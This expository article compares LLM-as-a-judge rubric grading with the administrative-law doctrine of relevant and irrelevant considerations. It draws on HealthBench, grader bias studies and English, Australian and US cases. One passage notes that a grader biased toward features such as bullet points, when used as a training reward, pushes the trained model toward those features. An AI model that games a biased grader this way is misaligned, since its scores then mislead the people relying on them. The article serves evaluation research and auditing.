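# Testing whether AI graders rely on legally irrelevant features of what they score

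## What is an AI grader, and what is a rubric meant to do?

An AI grader is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that people use to score or judge text or code. Researchers call the grader an "LLM judge" and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A rubric is the written list of criteria that the grader has to apply. Developers write rubrics in the hope that nothing outside the list will affect the result. Courts have long asked a similar question about officials, which is whether they considered what the law required and left out what it excluded.

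Researchers turned to AI graders because existing ways of scoring text had drawbacks. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by the words it shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that this word-matching often misses what matters in a story or a set of instructions, while expert readers catch it but are expensive and do not always agree. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of using a strong language model as the grader instead. Their GPT-4 grader matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans matched one another. They also listed weaknesses, including a preference for long answers and possibly for the grader's own answers.

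### From language model to grader

Someone can turn a model into a grader without retraining it, by writing a prompt that contains the item, the criteria and an instruction about the form of the reply. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the general scheme. The grader receives the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and sometimes a reference answer for comparison. It returns a result and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The result, or verdict, is a pass or fail, a number, or a choice between two answers.

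A medical case makes this concrete. A patient says that ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood-pressure drug, have not helped, and that readings still average 145/95. The answer under review says that a common next step is to add a low-dose thiazide diuretic, such as hydrochlorothiazide 12.5 mg. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this exchange to illustrate rubric grading, with a single criterion that covers both drug class and dose. It works better as an example with three separate criteria:

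1. The answer names a suitable drug class.
2. The answer gives a correct starting dose.
3. The answer tells the patient to consult the prescriber.

The answer meets criterion 1 because thiazide diuretics are among the first-line drugs in the international guidelines that *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape* reviews. It also meets criterion 2 if the rubric's author accepts 12.5 mg as the starting dose. It fails criterion 3 because it doesn't refer the patient back to the prescriber.

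*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes a full prompt for this kind of grading. The prompt contains the conversation, one criterion, and an instruction to return a short explanation and a true-or-false value. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, although examples introduced by "such as" are optional. If a criterion describes a fault, "true" means that the answer has it. Small drafting choices therefore change results. An answer with the right drug class but no dose fails the joined criterion, but gets credit for the class under the split version.

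### Three formats

In pairwise comparison, the grader compares two answers to the same patient and picks the better one or declares a tie. People often choose this way too, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems being compared. The order of the answers can also change the result. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in under 24%.

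Single-answer grading, or direct assessment, scores one answer at a time, say 7 out of 10. A 7 has no fixed meaning, and Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may shift when the grading model changes. The scores also don't always match the grader's own comparisons. Li and colleagues point out that a grader may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not rate the first as better when comparing them side by side.

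The remaining format turns every criterion into a yes-or-no question. The blood-pressure answer gets yes, yes, no. If the rubric's author has made the criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a few lines of ordinary code then work out the score:

score = points for the criteria met ÷ total positive points available = (5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.8

Some rubrics also contain negative criteria. If this rubric had an extra item worth −8 for advising the patient to double the dose of the drug that has not worked, an answer that met criteria 1 and 2 but gave that advice would score zero.

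Whether to use a rubric and which format to use are separate decisions. Pombal and colleagues, for example, supplied the same criteria in all three formats and changed only the form of the verdict. In one hybrid format, the rubric describes each level of a five-point scale and the grader picks the level that fits. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) liken this to a multiple-choice question in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*.

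### Where graders with rubrics are in use

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known rubric benchmark in medicine. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 distinct yes-or-no criteria, which physicians wrote for specific conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points and belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The formula above gives the score for each conversation, and a system's overall score is the average across conversations.

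For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of the search results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checked the summaries against 41,180 criteria and gave them 38.2% of the available points. The team's coders had no clinical expertise and could not have marked that many items by hand, so the figure depends on the grader. There is some reason to trust it, because in a sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, its grades matched physicians' grades slightly more closely than physicians' grades matched each other (macro-F1 of 0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement).

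Developers also use verdicts as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and shifts towards answers that score higher. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run in which a Gemini model graded a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 criteria each. The grading cost about $12. The mean rubric score in training rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. A check with a different grader also suggested improvement but was inconclusive. A grader that gives higher scores for bullet points makes benchmark results wrong, and when used in training it also leads the next model to write more of them.

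*New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes Markly, a tool from Singapore's education ministry that helps teachers give detailed feedback on geography essays, with English, history and social studies to follow. According to *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), the assessment organisation No More Marking had by April 2026 used AI judges for about a year in comparative judgement, which compares pieces of work in pairs. Screening job or grant applications has the same structure as marking, with the application as the item and the published requirements as the rubric.

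### Why people expected rubrics to remove bias

Much of the case for rubrics is that they replace vague questions with specific ones. Under a widely used prompt, which Gu and colleagues quote, the grader gives a mark from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A longer answer may well deserve a higher mark under that wording. Length is no reason for a higher mark under Criterion 2 of the blood-pressure rubric, because the dose is right or wrong however long the answer is.

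Splitting the judgement up also makes it easier to check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria that breaks evaluation into interpretable, auditable parts, so a reader who doubts one verdict can compare it with the text. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) lists lower susceptibility to grader bias as one advantage of concrete, well-defined items. Part of the reason, according to Pombal and colleagues, is that a yes-or-no verdict on one answer involves no second answer whose position could matter and no numerical scale to calibrate. They thought it might curb self-preference for the same reasons. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own or its model family's output higher than the output deserves. HealthBench also does not show its graders the points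 for each criterion, which would reveal which verdicts count most.

A rubric narrows the question the grader has to answer, but it does not change what the grader reads. A model that checks whether an answer contains a correct dose still processes the whole answer, including its layout and tone. The narrower question gives the model no reason to use those features, but it does not prevent them from affecting the score.

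Criteria also need interpretation. Whether a treatment is "suitable" under criterion 1 depends on the standard used, and standards vary. For example, the national protocol in Bangladesh, described in *Bangladesh HEARTS* (Jubayer, Ahsan-uz-Zaman and colleagues, 2026), starts patients on amlodipine, a calcium channel blocker, and adds other medicines in steps. Experts differ even when the standard is settled. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine and had pairs of physicians judge independently whether a response met each criterion. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared items. When a criterion is that open to interpretation, something other than the criterion can more easily determine the verdict.

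### Irrelevant features and three kinds of fault

The blood-pressure answer has many features that none of the three criteria covers, such as its length, whether it uses bullet points, how certain it sounds, and which model wrote it, which may be the same model that grades it. These features are irrelevant only in relation to this rubric. Pombal and colleagues' prompt uses "Is overly verbose" as a sample criterion, and under a rubric with that item, length would count. Length is also a proxy for things that do count here. A longer answer has more room to mention the prescriber, so a grader that passes long answers more often on criterion 3 may be applying that criterion correctly.

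But suppose the grader passes the original answer on criterion 3, even though the answer never mentions the prescriber. This is a false pass, and we can't tell from it alone what caused the error.

The cause may be random inconsistency, where the grader gives a different verdict when it grades the same answer again. Every comparison between graders or rubrics has to allow for this. When Hisada and colleagues replaced a machine-translated rubric with their Japanese version, verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the modified criteria, but 7.3% of verdicts in their study flipped on re-grading, so the rewriting may account for only part of the change. Repeating the grading and taking the majority verdict reduces this error, provided the grader gets the item right more often than not.

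A systematic bias from an irrelevant feature pushes verdicts in one direction, and repeating the grading does not remove it. Christodoulou and Wheadon separate reliability, whether a test gives the same result each time, from validity, whether it measures what it should. Their example is a ten-word spelling test, which different markers will score alike but which reveals little about how well a pupil writes. Similarly, a grader that passed every answer with bullet points would be reliable but not valid. Xu and colleagues measured a bias caused by the layout of the rubric itself. They listed the options on a five-point scale in ten different orders, with each score appearing equally often in each position, so a grader unaffected by position would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%.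 OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias. Running the same prompt again would not have revealed either bias.

A grader may also fail to apply the criterion at all. It may not know the correct starting dose, or may treat any mention of a doctor as advice to consult one. Bagaria and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a HealthBench criterion and the other to violate it. The verdict reversed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. This figure is a poor estimate of how today's best graders perform, because the grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model well behind current ones. Another small model wrote the answers, and some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. The result also doesn't show that the grader relied on length, tone or another irrelevant feature, since it could have misunderstood the criterion or lacked the knowledge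 to apply it.

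## When does administrative law say a decision-maker considered the wrong things?

A grader's mistaken verdict does not by itself show what caused it, and judges have the same difficulty with official decisions. In judicial review, a court checks whether a minister, council or agency has used its powers lawfully. The court does not judge whether the decision was a good one, but it can set it aside if the official ignored something the governing statute required them to consider, or relied on something the statute ruled out.

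### Required, excluded and permitted considerations

English lawyers usually take their statement of the rule from *R v Somerset County Council ex parte Fewings*, a case about stag hunting. In August 1993 Somerset County Council voted by 26 to 22 to ban hunting deer with hounds on Over Stowey Customs Common. According to a published case summary, the Quantock Staghounds had hunted on these 148 acres since 1917, and the council's main reason for the ban was cruelty to the deer. The council managed the land under the Local Government Act 1972, which allowed it to acquire land for the "benefit, improvement or development" of its area.

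Mr Justice Laws quashed the ban. The Independent reported his view that the Act did not entitle councillors to make local people live by their moral opinions about hunting. The Court of Appeal upheld him in 1995, by two to one. The dissenting judge, Lord Justice Simon Brown, wrote the passage that later courts took up. He divided considerations into three classes:

- required: the statute, expressly or by implication, obliges the decision-maker to take them into account;
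- excluded: the statute clearly obliges the decision-maker to leave them out;
- permitted: the decision-maker may take them into account, if he or she thinks it right to do so.

The judges disagreed about how cruelty bore on the decision, and the result depended on how they read "benefit" and what question the councillors had asked themselves. Casemine's *R. v. Somerset CC Ex p. Fewings (Quantock Staghounds)* explains that Simon Brown read "benefit" broadly enough to cover ethical objections, so councillors could weigh them. The majority held that the council had behaved like a private landowner, who needs no statutory reason for a ban, and had not properly asked whether this ban would benefit the area. They left open the possibility of a similar ban on proper grounds.

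In 2020 the UK Supreme Court adopted the three classes in a case about a third runway at Heathrow, and traced them to a 1981 New Zealand judgment, *CREEDNZ v Governor General*. In that judgment, Mr Justice Cooke stressed that the required class is narrow. A consideration does not become compulsory just because many people, or the court itself, would have taken it into account. He made an exception for matters so obviously important to a particular decision that ignoring them would defeat the intention of the Act, even where the Act does not mention them. The Supreme Court equated this exception with *Wednesbury* irrationality, a test named after a 1948 case that broadly covers decisions no reasonable authority could make. Otherwise, officials do not have to go through every conceivably relevant matter and decide to discount it.

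Statutes seldom list the considerations they exclude, so courts usually have to infer them from the nature of the power. In November 1993 a jury convicted Robert Thompson and Jon Venables of murdering two-year-old James Bulger when they were ten. The Home Secretary then had to fix the tariff, the part of their detention that served punishment and deterrence. The trial judge suggested eight years and the Lord Chief Justice ten. The Home Secretary chose 15, and his decision letters cited public concern. According to the House of Lords speeches in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte T* (1997), usually known as *Venables*, the public had sent him a petition with some 278,300 signatures urging detention for life and over 20,000 coupons cut from a newspaper demanding the same. Only 33 letters agreed with the judges or asked for a lower tariff.

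The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the Home Secretary should not have relied on this material. Lord Goff reasoned that fixing a tariff closely resembles sentencing, so the Home Secretary had to work within the same constraints as a judge. O'Hanlon (1997), in *Tariff element in sentences on child murderers wrong*, reports his view that a sentencer may consider general public concern, for example about a common type of offence, but not a clamour for one offender to be punished severely. A majority also held that the Home Secretary's policy was unlawful because he was required to consider a detained child's welfare, and the policy left no room to consider the boys' progress and development during the tariff period.

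In *R v Ealing London Borough Council, ex parte Times Newspapers* (1986), the court used the purpose of the statute to decide which considerations were relevant. Earlier that year, News International had moved its newspaper production from Fleet Street to Wapping, and print workers who refused to go had lost their jobs. *Learning from the past* (McMenemy, 2025) reports that more than 30 councils removed the company's papers from their libraries in support of the workers. The Public Libraries and Museums Act 1964 required a "comprehensive and efficient" service for everyone who wanted to use it, and the court held that councillors' political sympathies had no bearing on that duty. The ban was unlawful because of the reason behind it, and a library could presumably have dropped the same papers because nobody read them.

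### Relevance is for the court, weight is for the official

Finding that something is relevant does not settle how much it should count. The leading authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Stores Limited v. Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (1995). Tesco and a rival developer, Tarmac, each wanted to build a superstore in Witney, an Oxfordshire town with one river bridge and severe congestion. Tesco offered to pay the full £6.6 million cost of a relief road with a second crossing. The planning inspector recommended Tesco's site, but the Secretary of State overruled her and chose Tarmac's. He reasoned that the connection between the store and the road was tenuous, because a superstore would generate less than 10% more traffic than the offices already permitted, and he declined to treat the money as a reason for preferring Tesco.

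Tesco argued that the Secretary of State had failed to have regard to a "material consideration", as the planning legislation required. "Material" here means "relevant". It has a different meaning in the law on remedies, where an error is material if it could have changed the outcome. Lord Keith held that courts decide whether a consideration is relevant and the decision-maker decides how much weight to give it. Tesco's offer was relevant, but the Secretary of State had considered it and, following his published policy against disproportionate payments by developers, had given it little or no weight. He was entitled to do so, and Tesco lost.

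Tesco's barrister argued as a fallback that a relevant consideration must carry at least some weight. Lord Hoffmann dismissed the distinction between very little weight and none as "scholasticism". An official may lawfully consider an offer and rationally give it no weight, but acts unlawfully if they forget the offer or wrongly believe that the law forbids looking at it, even if the resulting decision is identical.

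The split exists because judges who fixed the weights would be making the planning decisions themselves. Lord Hoffmann contrasted this with American planning law, under which courts examine whether a developer's contribution is proportionate to the need the development creates. He accepted that the English approach might be less transparent.

Officials' freedom to decide how much weight to give each factor has limits. Crown Law's *What weight applies to different factors?*, guidance for New Zealand officials, explains that a statute may give a factor more or less weight, and that officials may have to keep to a weighting they have promised. Courts can also intervene when the weighting is palpably unreasonable. In practice, some courts go further than this principle suggests. In *Re Fong Thin Choo* (1991), Singapore's High Court faulted customs officials for placing "undue weight" on certain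 documents as proof that a company had never exported its cigarettes.

### The American version

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that this normally includes cases where an agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. It also includes cases where the agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence, or is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view could account for it.

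The Court's main criticism in *State Farm* was that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had never considered simply requiring airbags. The agency had issued a rule that carmakers could meet with airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the rule in 1981 because manufacturers mostly planned to fit automatic belts that people could easily detach, which made the safety benefit doubtful. The Court also found that the agency had been too quick to dismiss the benefits of the belts. An English court applying *Tesco* would probably have been slower to make that second criticism, which comes close to a judgement about weight.

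Cost can be an excluded factor under one section of a statute and a required factor under another. Bull and Ellig (2019) note that Congress often directs particular agencies to consider the economic effects of their regulations, or prohibits them from doing so. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not consider cost when it set national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act, because the Act tied those standards to public health. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held that the agency had to consider cost before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants, because that part of the Act allowed regulation only where "appropriate and necessary".

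### When does an irrelevant consideration defeat a decision?

Officials often have several reasons for a decision, and sometimes only one of them is bad. Legal systems differ on how much the bad reason must have mattered before a court will intervene.

In *Lines International Holding v Singapore Tourist Promotion Board* (1997), Singapore's High Court looked for the main reason for the port authority's decision. The authority's policy was to refuse a cruise ship a berth if more than 30% of the operator's cruises over three months were "cruises to nowhere". These cruises left Singapore's waters and returned without calling at another port, and were mainly for gambling. An operator argued that the authority had wrongly assumed that gambling in international waters was unlawful. The court found that the authority was mainly worried that a reputation as a hub for gambling cruises would hold back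 the industry. The challenge failed because the alleged assumption was not the substantial reason for the decision.

This approach ranks the official's actual reasons. Its weakness is that a minor reason can tip a close decision without being the substantial one.

England and Wales use a counterfactual test. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has required the High Court to refuse relief if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The court can still grant relief for reasons of exceptional public interest. Before the change, judges generally refused relief on this ground only if the outcome would inevitably have been the same, so the section made challenges harder to win. The court may now have to refuse relief even when a bad reason features prominently in the decision letter.

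In planning appeals, English courts have used a threshold that is easier for challengers to meet. Estates Gazette reports a case in which only one permission, or very few, could be granted, but the planning inspector had not properly considered competing sites. The court held his decision unlawful because taking those sites into account would have created "a real possibility" of a different result.

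The Australian rule began with *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to Aboriginal owners, and the statute required him to comment on any detriment to other people. His report understated the effect on a mining company with an interest in a uranium deposit there. The company wrote to the government to correct the report, but officials left the correction out of the briefing for the minister who approved the grant. The High Court of Australia held that the minister had to consider the detriment using the most current information available to him, and his decision could not stand. Justice Mason added that a court need not set aside a decision for ignoring a required consideration so insignificant that it could not have materially affected the decision.

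Later cases turned this into a general threshold. In *Hossain v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018), a tribunal made a legal error about one requirement for a visa. The applicant also owed the government money, which was enough on its own to refuse the visa, so the error did not affect the outcome. Under *LPDT v Minister for Immigration* (2024), the test is whether the decision could realistically have been different without the error. The applicant does not have to show that it would have been.

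Courts don't attach percentages to these phrases, but suppose a judge thinks there was a one-in-five chance that the official would have decided differently without the bad consideration. An Australian court would probably intervene, since one in five is a realistic possibility. An English court applying section 31(2A) might well refuse relief, because the outcome was 80% likely to be the same. Under the *Lines* approach, the judge would still need to know which reason was the substantial one. The legal consequences also differ, since an immaterial error usually leaves an Australian decision valid, whereas section 31(2A) denies a remedy for conduct that was unlawful.

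Judges have to estimate these chances because no court can make the same Home Secretary fix the same tariff again without knowing about the petitions. Someone testing an AI grader can do something close to this. In *Venables*, the gap between the Lord Chief Justice's 10 years and the Home Secretary's 15 suggests that the petitions had an effect. But the Home Secretary's letters also cited the need to maintain confidence in the criminal justice system, and he may have taken a harsher view than the judges, so the gap isn't proof.

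Even a successful applicant may gain little, because the official normally has to decide again and may lawfully reach the same result for proper reasons.

### How do courts find out what an official considered?

Courts begin with the statute, because it determines what the decision-maker should have considered. If the statute doesn't list the relevant considerations, judges infer them from its subject matter, scope and purpose, as Justice Mason did in *Peko-Wallsend*. Courts then decide, as a question of fact, what the decision-maker actually considered, whether that was one official or 26 councillors. They rely mainly on documents to do this.

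The decision letter is often the best evidence of what the decision-maker considered. In *Venables* it referred to the petitions outright. In *Tesco* the letter was less clear. The Secretary of State wrote that the offer of funding "cannot" be a reason for granting permission, and Tesco took this to mean that he thought the law barred him from considering the offer. In the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann concluded that "cannot" meant only that treating the offer as a reason would be inconsistent with the Secretary of State's policy, because his department had acknowledged in its guidance that policy could not make a relevant matter irrelevant.

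In the Heathrow case, the UK Supreme Court had to do more to reconstruct the minister's reasoning. Campaigners argued that when the Secretary of State backed the runway, he thought the law barred him from considering the Paris Agreement on climate change. They relied partly on his own barrister's submission to the lower court that the planning statute required him to ignore it. The Supreme Court said that a barrister's submission on the law is not evidence of what a minister thought. The published policy statement and the evidence of two officials showed that he had followed expert advice that existing domestic measures could be compatible with the Agreement's target. He had considered going further and decided against it. Courts are warier of explanations that officials give only after someone challenges the decision.

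Other documents can fill gaps in the reasons or contradict them. In *Peko-Wallsend*, the mining company's letters in the government's files proved the omission. In the library dispute, Hansard (1986) refers to a minister's statement that certain councils had kept their bans against sound legal advice. If he was right, those bans are hard to explain as an honest misunderstanding of the Act. Records of debates need more caution, since the other members may not share one speaker's motive. Casemine notes that the judges in *Fewings* drew on a 1915 case to illustrate that isolated improper remarks are not enough to overturn a decision of this kind.

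American courts normally review only the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided, but they have occasionally looked behind it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court found this explanation contrived, because the evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had then looked for another department to request it. Courts may find it even harder to reconstruct officials' reasons when the officials used AI to sort cases, as they did in the dispute that led to a 2026 ruling on humanities grants.

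Officials sometimes give no reasons for a decision. Lord Hoffmann observed in *Tesco* that planning authorities gave none when they granted permission. In an earlier case about superstores in Plymouth, the lack of reasons made it difficult to tell whether the council thought the benefits on offer overcame a planning objection or were merely attractive.

A judge may then have to infer the error from the result. Justice Dixon explained in *Avon Downs v Federal Commissioner of Taxation* (1949), an Australian tax case, that if a result looks unreasonable on the assumption that the official asked the right question and considered the right things, that assumption may be false, even if nobody can identify the exact error. The House of Lords limited such inferences in *R v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, ex parte Lonrho* (1989). If an official has no duty to give reasons, the absence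 of reasons is not in itself evidence that the decision was irrational. The court may infer that there was no rational reason only if the other known facts point overwhelmingly to a different decision.

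## How can the legal test be applied to a grader and its rubric?

The legal test can be applied to a grader by treating the rubric as the statute, the rubric's author as the legislature, the grader as the official, each verdict as a decision, and an auditor as the court. The auditor works out from the rubric what the grader must and must not consider, then finds out what actually influenced the verdict.

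### Sorting the features of an answer

Criterion 2 of the blood-pressure rubric requires the answer to give a correct starting dose. The required considerations are the dose (12.5 mg) and the drug, because 12.5 mg would be the wrong dose of many other medicines. If the rubric doesn't name a guideline, the grader may use any reputable one, so the choice of guideline is a permitted consideration. Length, tone and other features that no criterion covers are excluded considerations, even though the rubric never mentions them.

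Treating a feature as irrelevant because the rubric doesn't mention it departs from the law on discretion, where officials are often free to choose whether to consider factors the statute doesn't mention. But a grader applying a yes-or-no criterion has a question to answer, unlike a council with discretion to decide what benefits its area, so a feature with no bearing on the answer has no proper role. The closer legal comparison is a precondition, a fact that must be true before an authority may act. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (Williams, 2022) discusses how courts might review automated findings of this kind. One option is for the court to define the condition to within a reasonable range and let the authority decide within it. "Suitable drug class" in criterion 1 works the same way, with a range that includes a thiazide and amlodipine but not an antibiotic.

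Now suppose the author replaces the three criteria with an instruction to rate "overall quality" out of ten. The classes change:

| Feature of the answer | "Gives a correct starting dose" | "Overall quality" |
|---|---|---|
| The dose | Required | Required, by implication |
| Advice to consult the prescriber | Excluded | Permitted, perhaps required |
| Length | Excluded | Permitted |
| Bullet points | Excluded | Permitted |
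| Confident tone | Excluded | Permitted |
| Which model wrote it | Excluded | Excluded |

Advice to consult the prescriber earns points under criterion 3 but is irrelevant to criterion 2. A grader that gives credit for a wrong dose because the answer includes this advice has therefore made an error, even though the rubric covers both.

An auditor has little ground to object if bullet points raise an answer's score for "overall quality" from 6 to 7. Layout is part of quality on a fair reading, and under *Tesco* the grader, as decision-maker, chooses how much weight to give it. But if bullet points turn a fail on criterion 2 into a pass, the grader has relied on something irrelevant. The narrow rubric also removes most of the weighing, since its author has already fixed the points. A grader is harder to fault under vague criteria only because it has fewer rules to break.

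### Proper criteria and faithful grading

Whether the criteria are proper is a separate question from whether the grader follows them. Suppose a hospital adds a criterion worth five points for using bullet points. A grader that awards those points accurately is working correctly, and the hospital is at fault for adding the criterion. But if a grader using the original rubric passes longer answers on criterion 3 without checking for the advice, the fault is in the grader, and rewriting the rubric may not help.

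For the first question, the rubric is more like a policy that an official adopts under an Act of Parliament than the Act itself, because British courts don't ask whether an Act contains the right criteria. The Home Secretary's tariff policy in *Venables* was unlawful because it excluded something he had to consider. In a grant programme, the published call for applications sets the purpose, as an Act does, the rubric is the funder's policy for carrying it out, and the grader applies that policy. If the call is for soil research and the rubric gives points for elegant prose, the rubric is at fault even if the grader applies it accurately.

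Evidence on the first question doesn't answer the second. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, describes a hypothetical in which the US Food and Drug Administration must consider three factors when it regulates drugs. The agency trains a model on data about all three and supplies all three as inputs, so it appears to comply. But the model may place 99.99% of its weight on two of them, or rely on a prohibited fourth factor that it inferred from the training data. Likewise, physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, which is a good reason to trust the criteria but not evidence that a grader applies them.

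### Earlier work on automated decisions

Legal scholars began applying the relevance rules to automated decisions before anyone used language models as graders. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, wrote mainly about risk tools, such as one that Durham police used to forecast reoffending when choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme. She proposed that an official deciding whether such a forecast is relevant should consider four things:

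- whether the inputs have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision;
- how accurate the tool is in live use;
- how much depends on matters outside the tool;
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction.

Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, recommended the same list to government lawyers in his 2025 lecture *AI and Public Law*. He added that officials may be relying on an irrelevant consideration if they use an output for a decision it was never meant to support, and may be leaving out relevant ones if they follow the output and ignore everything else. Both warnings apply to a grant panel that receives a list of AI scores.

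Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, set out questions for judges and lawyers reviewing automated decisions by public bodies. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treated an automated decision as a process that starts well before the system produces an output. They argue that the duty to consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant applies when developers train a model as well as when someone uses it. A reviewer could check this without understanding how the model works, by examining the factors its designer selected, the training data, the data entered for the particular decision, any inferences the model drew, and the outputs that people relied on.

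If an exam board trains a grader on ten years of past marks from examiners who tended to reward long essays, the grader may learn to reward length even if the board's rubric never mentions it. An auditor who reads only the rubric and the prompt will miss the most likely source of the problem, which is the training data.

Still, this kind of inspection is less useful for a language model than for a police risk tool. The designer of a risk tool chooses its inputs and can delete marital status from the list, but nobody can remove length or tone from an essay and still have an essay to grade. Training data is also hard to obtain. *FAR from the APA* (Goodwin and Salem, Notice & Comment, 2026) argues that the usual procurement route for commercial software gives US agencies little power to make suppliers disclose how they trained a model. An auditor of a language-model grader therefore has to rely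 more on experiments that change the item and compare verdicts.

### The problem of proxies

Oswald quotes the criminologist Richard Berk, who argued that a forecaster may use shoe size if it helps to predict reoffending: "Why shoe size matters is immaterial." She suspects he was partly joking, but his remark shows that statisticians and lawyers mean different things by relevance. A feature is relevant to a statistician if it improves the prediction, and to a lawyer if the official's power allows the official to act on it.

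Length, like shoe size, can predict an outcome without being relevant to it, though it is easier to see why length predicts whether an answer tells the patient to consult the prescriber. Forecasters use proxies because they cannot observe the future, but a grader applying criterion 3 can check whether the advice is in the text. Suppose 90% of long answers contain it. A grader that passed every long answer would be right about 90% of them without checking any, but it would wrongly pass the other 10%, which are the answers the criterion is meant to catch. Oswald discusses a similar difficulty, the "group-to-individual" problem, in which people treat a fact about a group as though it were a fact about one member.

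Cobbe and colleagues note that using a proxy can lead to both kinds of legal error, because the decision then relies on something that is not itself relevant and ignores something that is. The grader that checks length instead of looking for the advice makes both errors.

Some criteria concern matters outside the text, such as whether an applicant is likely to finish a project. A grader can hardly avoid using proxies for these, and a sensible way to screen them is Oswald's first question, which is whether there is an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose. A grader could easily justify relying on a record of finished projects, but not on a confident writing style, even if confident applicants finish slightly more often.

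A program can be highly accurate and still rely on a bad proxy. Oswald describes an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin with programs that classified documents as being about Christianity or atheism. One program scored well on test data but relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Re". People who saw only the accuracy figures tended to choose it over a program that would have worked better in practice. Similarly, a grader that relies on length could agree closely with human markers if length and quality were correlated in the test set.

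Hiding an excluded fact may not stop a grader from relying on it. *Machine Rulemaking* describes a system Amazon tried to build for ranking job applicants, which marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers tried to neutralise the bias but could not guarantee that the system would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned the project.

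### Turning materiality into a measurement

A feature can change a score without changing anything that depends on the score. Suppose an answer *x* has the score *s*(*x*), and *x′* is the same answer after a counterfactual edit, such as putting its sentences into bullet points. The feature changes the score if *s*(*x′*) differs from *s*(*x*). It is material to a pass only if one of the two scores reaches the pass mark and the other doesn't.

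Suppose bullet points cause the grader to wrongly pass the blood-pressure answer on criterion 3, raising its score from 0.8 to 1.0. If the pass mark is 0.7, the answer passes either way and the error is immaterial. If the pass mark is 0.9, the answer passes only because of the bullet points. The error can also change who wins an award, because a rival answer that scored 0.8 would have tied for first place but now loses.

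How the scores are used matters as much as the size of the shift. If a feature adds the same amount to every applicant's score, the ranking stays the same, but more applicants reach a fixed pass mark. On a benchmark of 100 conversations, one false pass worth 0.2 raises a system's average by only 0.002, which changes the ranking only if two systems are nearly tied. When developers use scores as a training reward, the model learns from the score itself, so a small error can affect training even if it would not have moved a score across a pass mark.

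Auditors can also run a grader repeatedly to measure how often removing an irrelevant feature changes the result, which judges have to estimate. Suppose an application always fails in its original form, but passes on one run in five after an edit removes an irrelevant feature. That would probably be enough for an Australian court but perhaps not for an English one applying section 31(2A), so an auditor has to choose a threshold before calling an influence material.

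### Objections to the analogy

Most graders are not used to exercise public power, and nobody can seek judicial review of a benchmark score. But an auditor can still borrow administrative law's way of examining a process. Cobbe and colleagues do this, while saying explicitly that they are not arguing for public-sector standards in the private sector. A private developer who publishes a rubric has told readers what the score measures. If length affected the score but isn't in the rubric, the developer has misinformed them, whether or not anyone has a legal remedy. The legal test applies more literally when a public body uses a grader. In Notice & Comment, Goodwin and Salem argue that if a model relies on an improper factor, the agency that deployed it has in effect relied on that factor too, and has no way of knowing.

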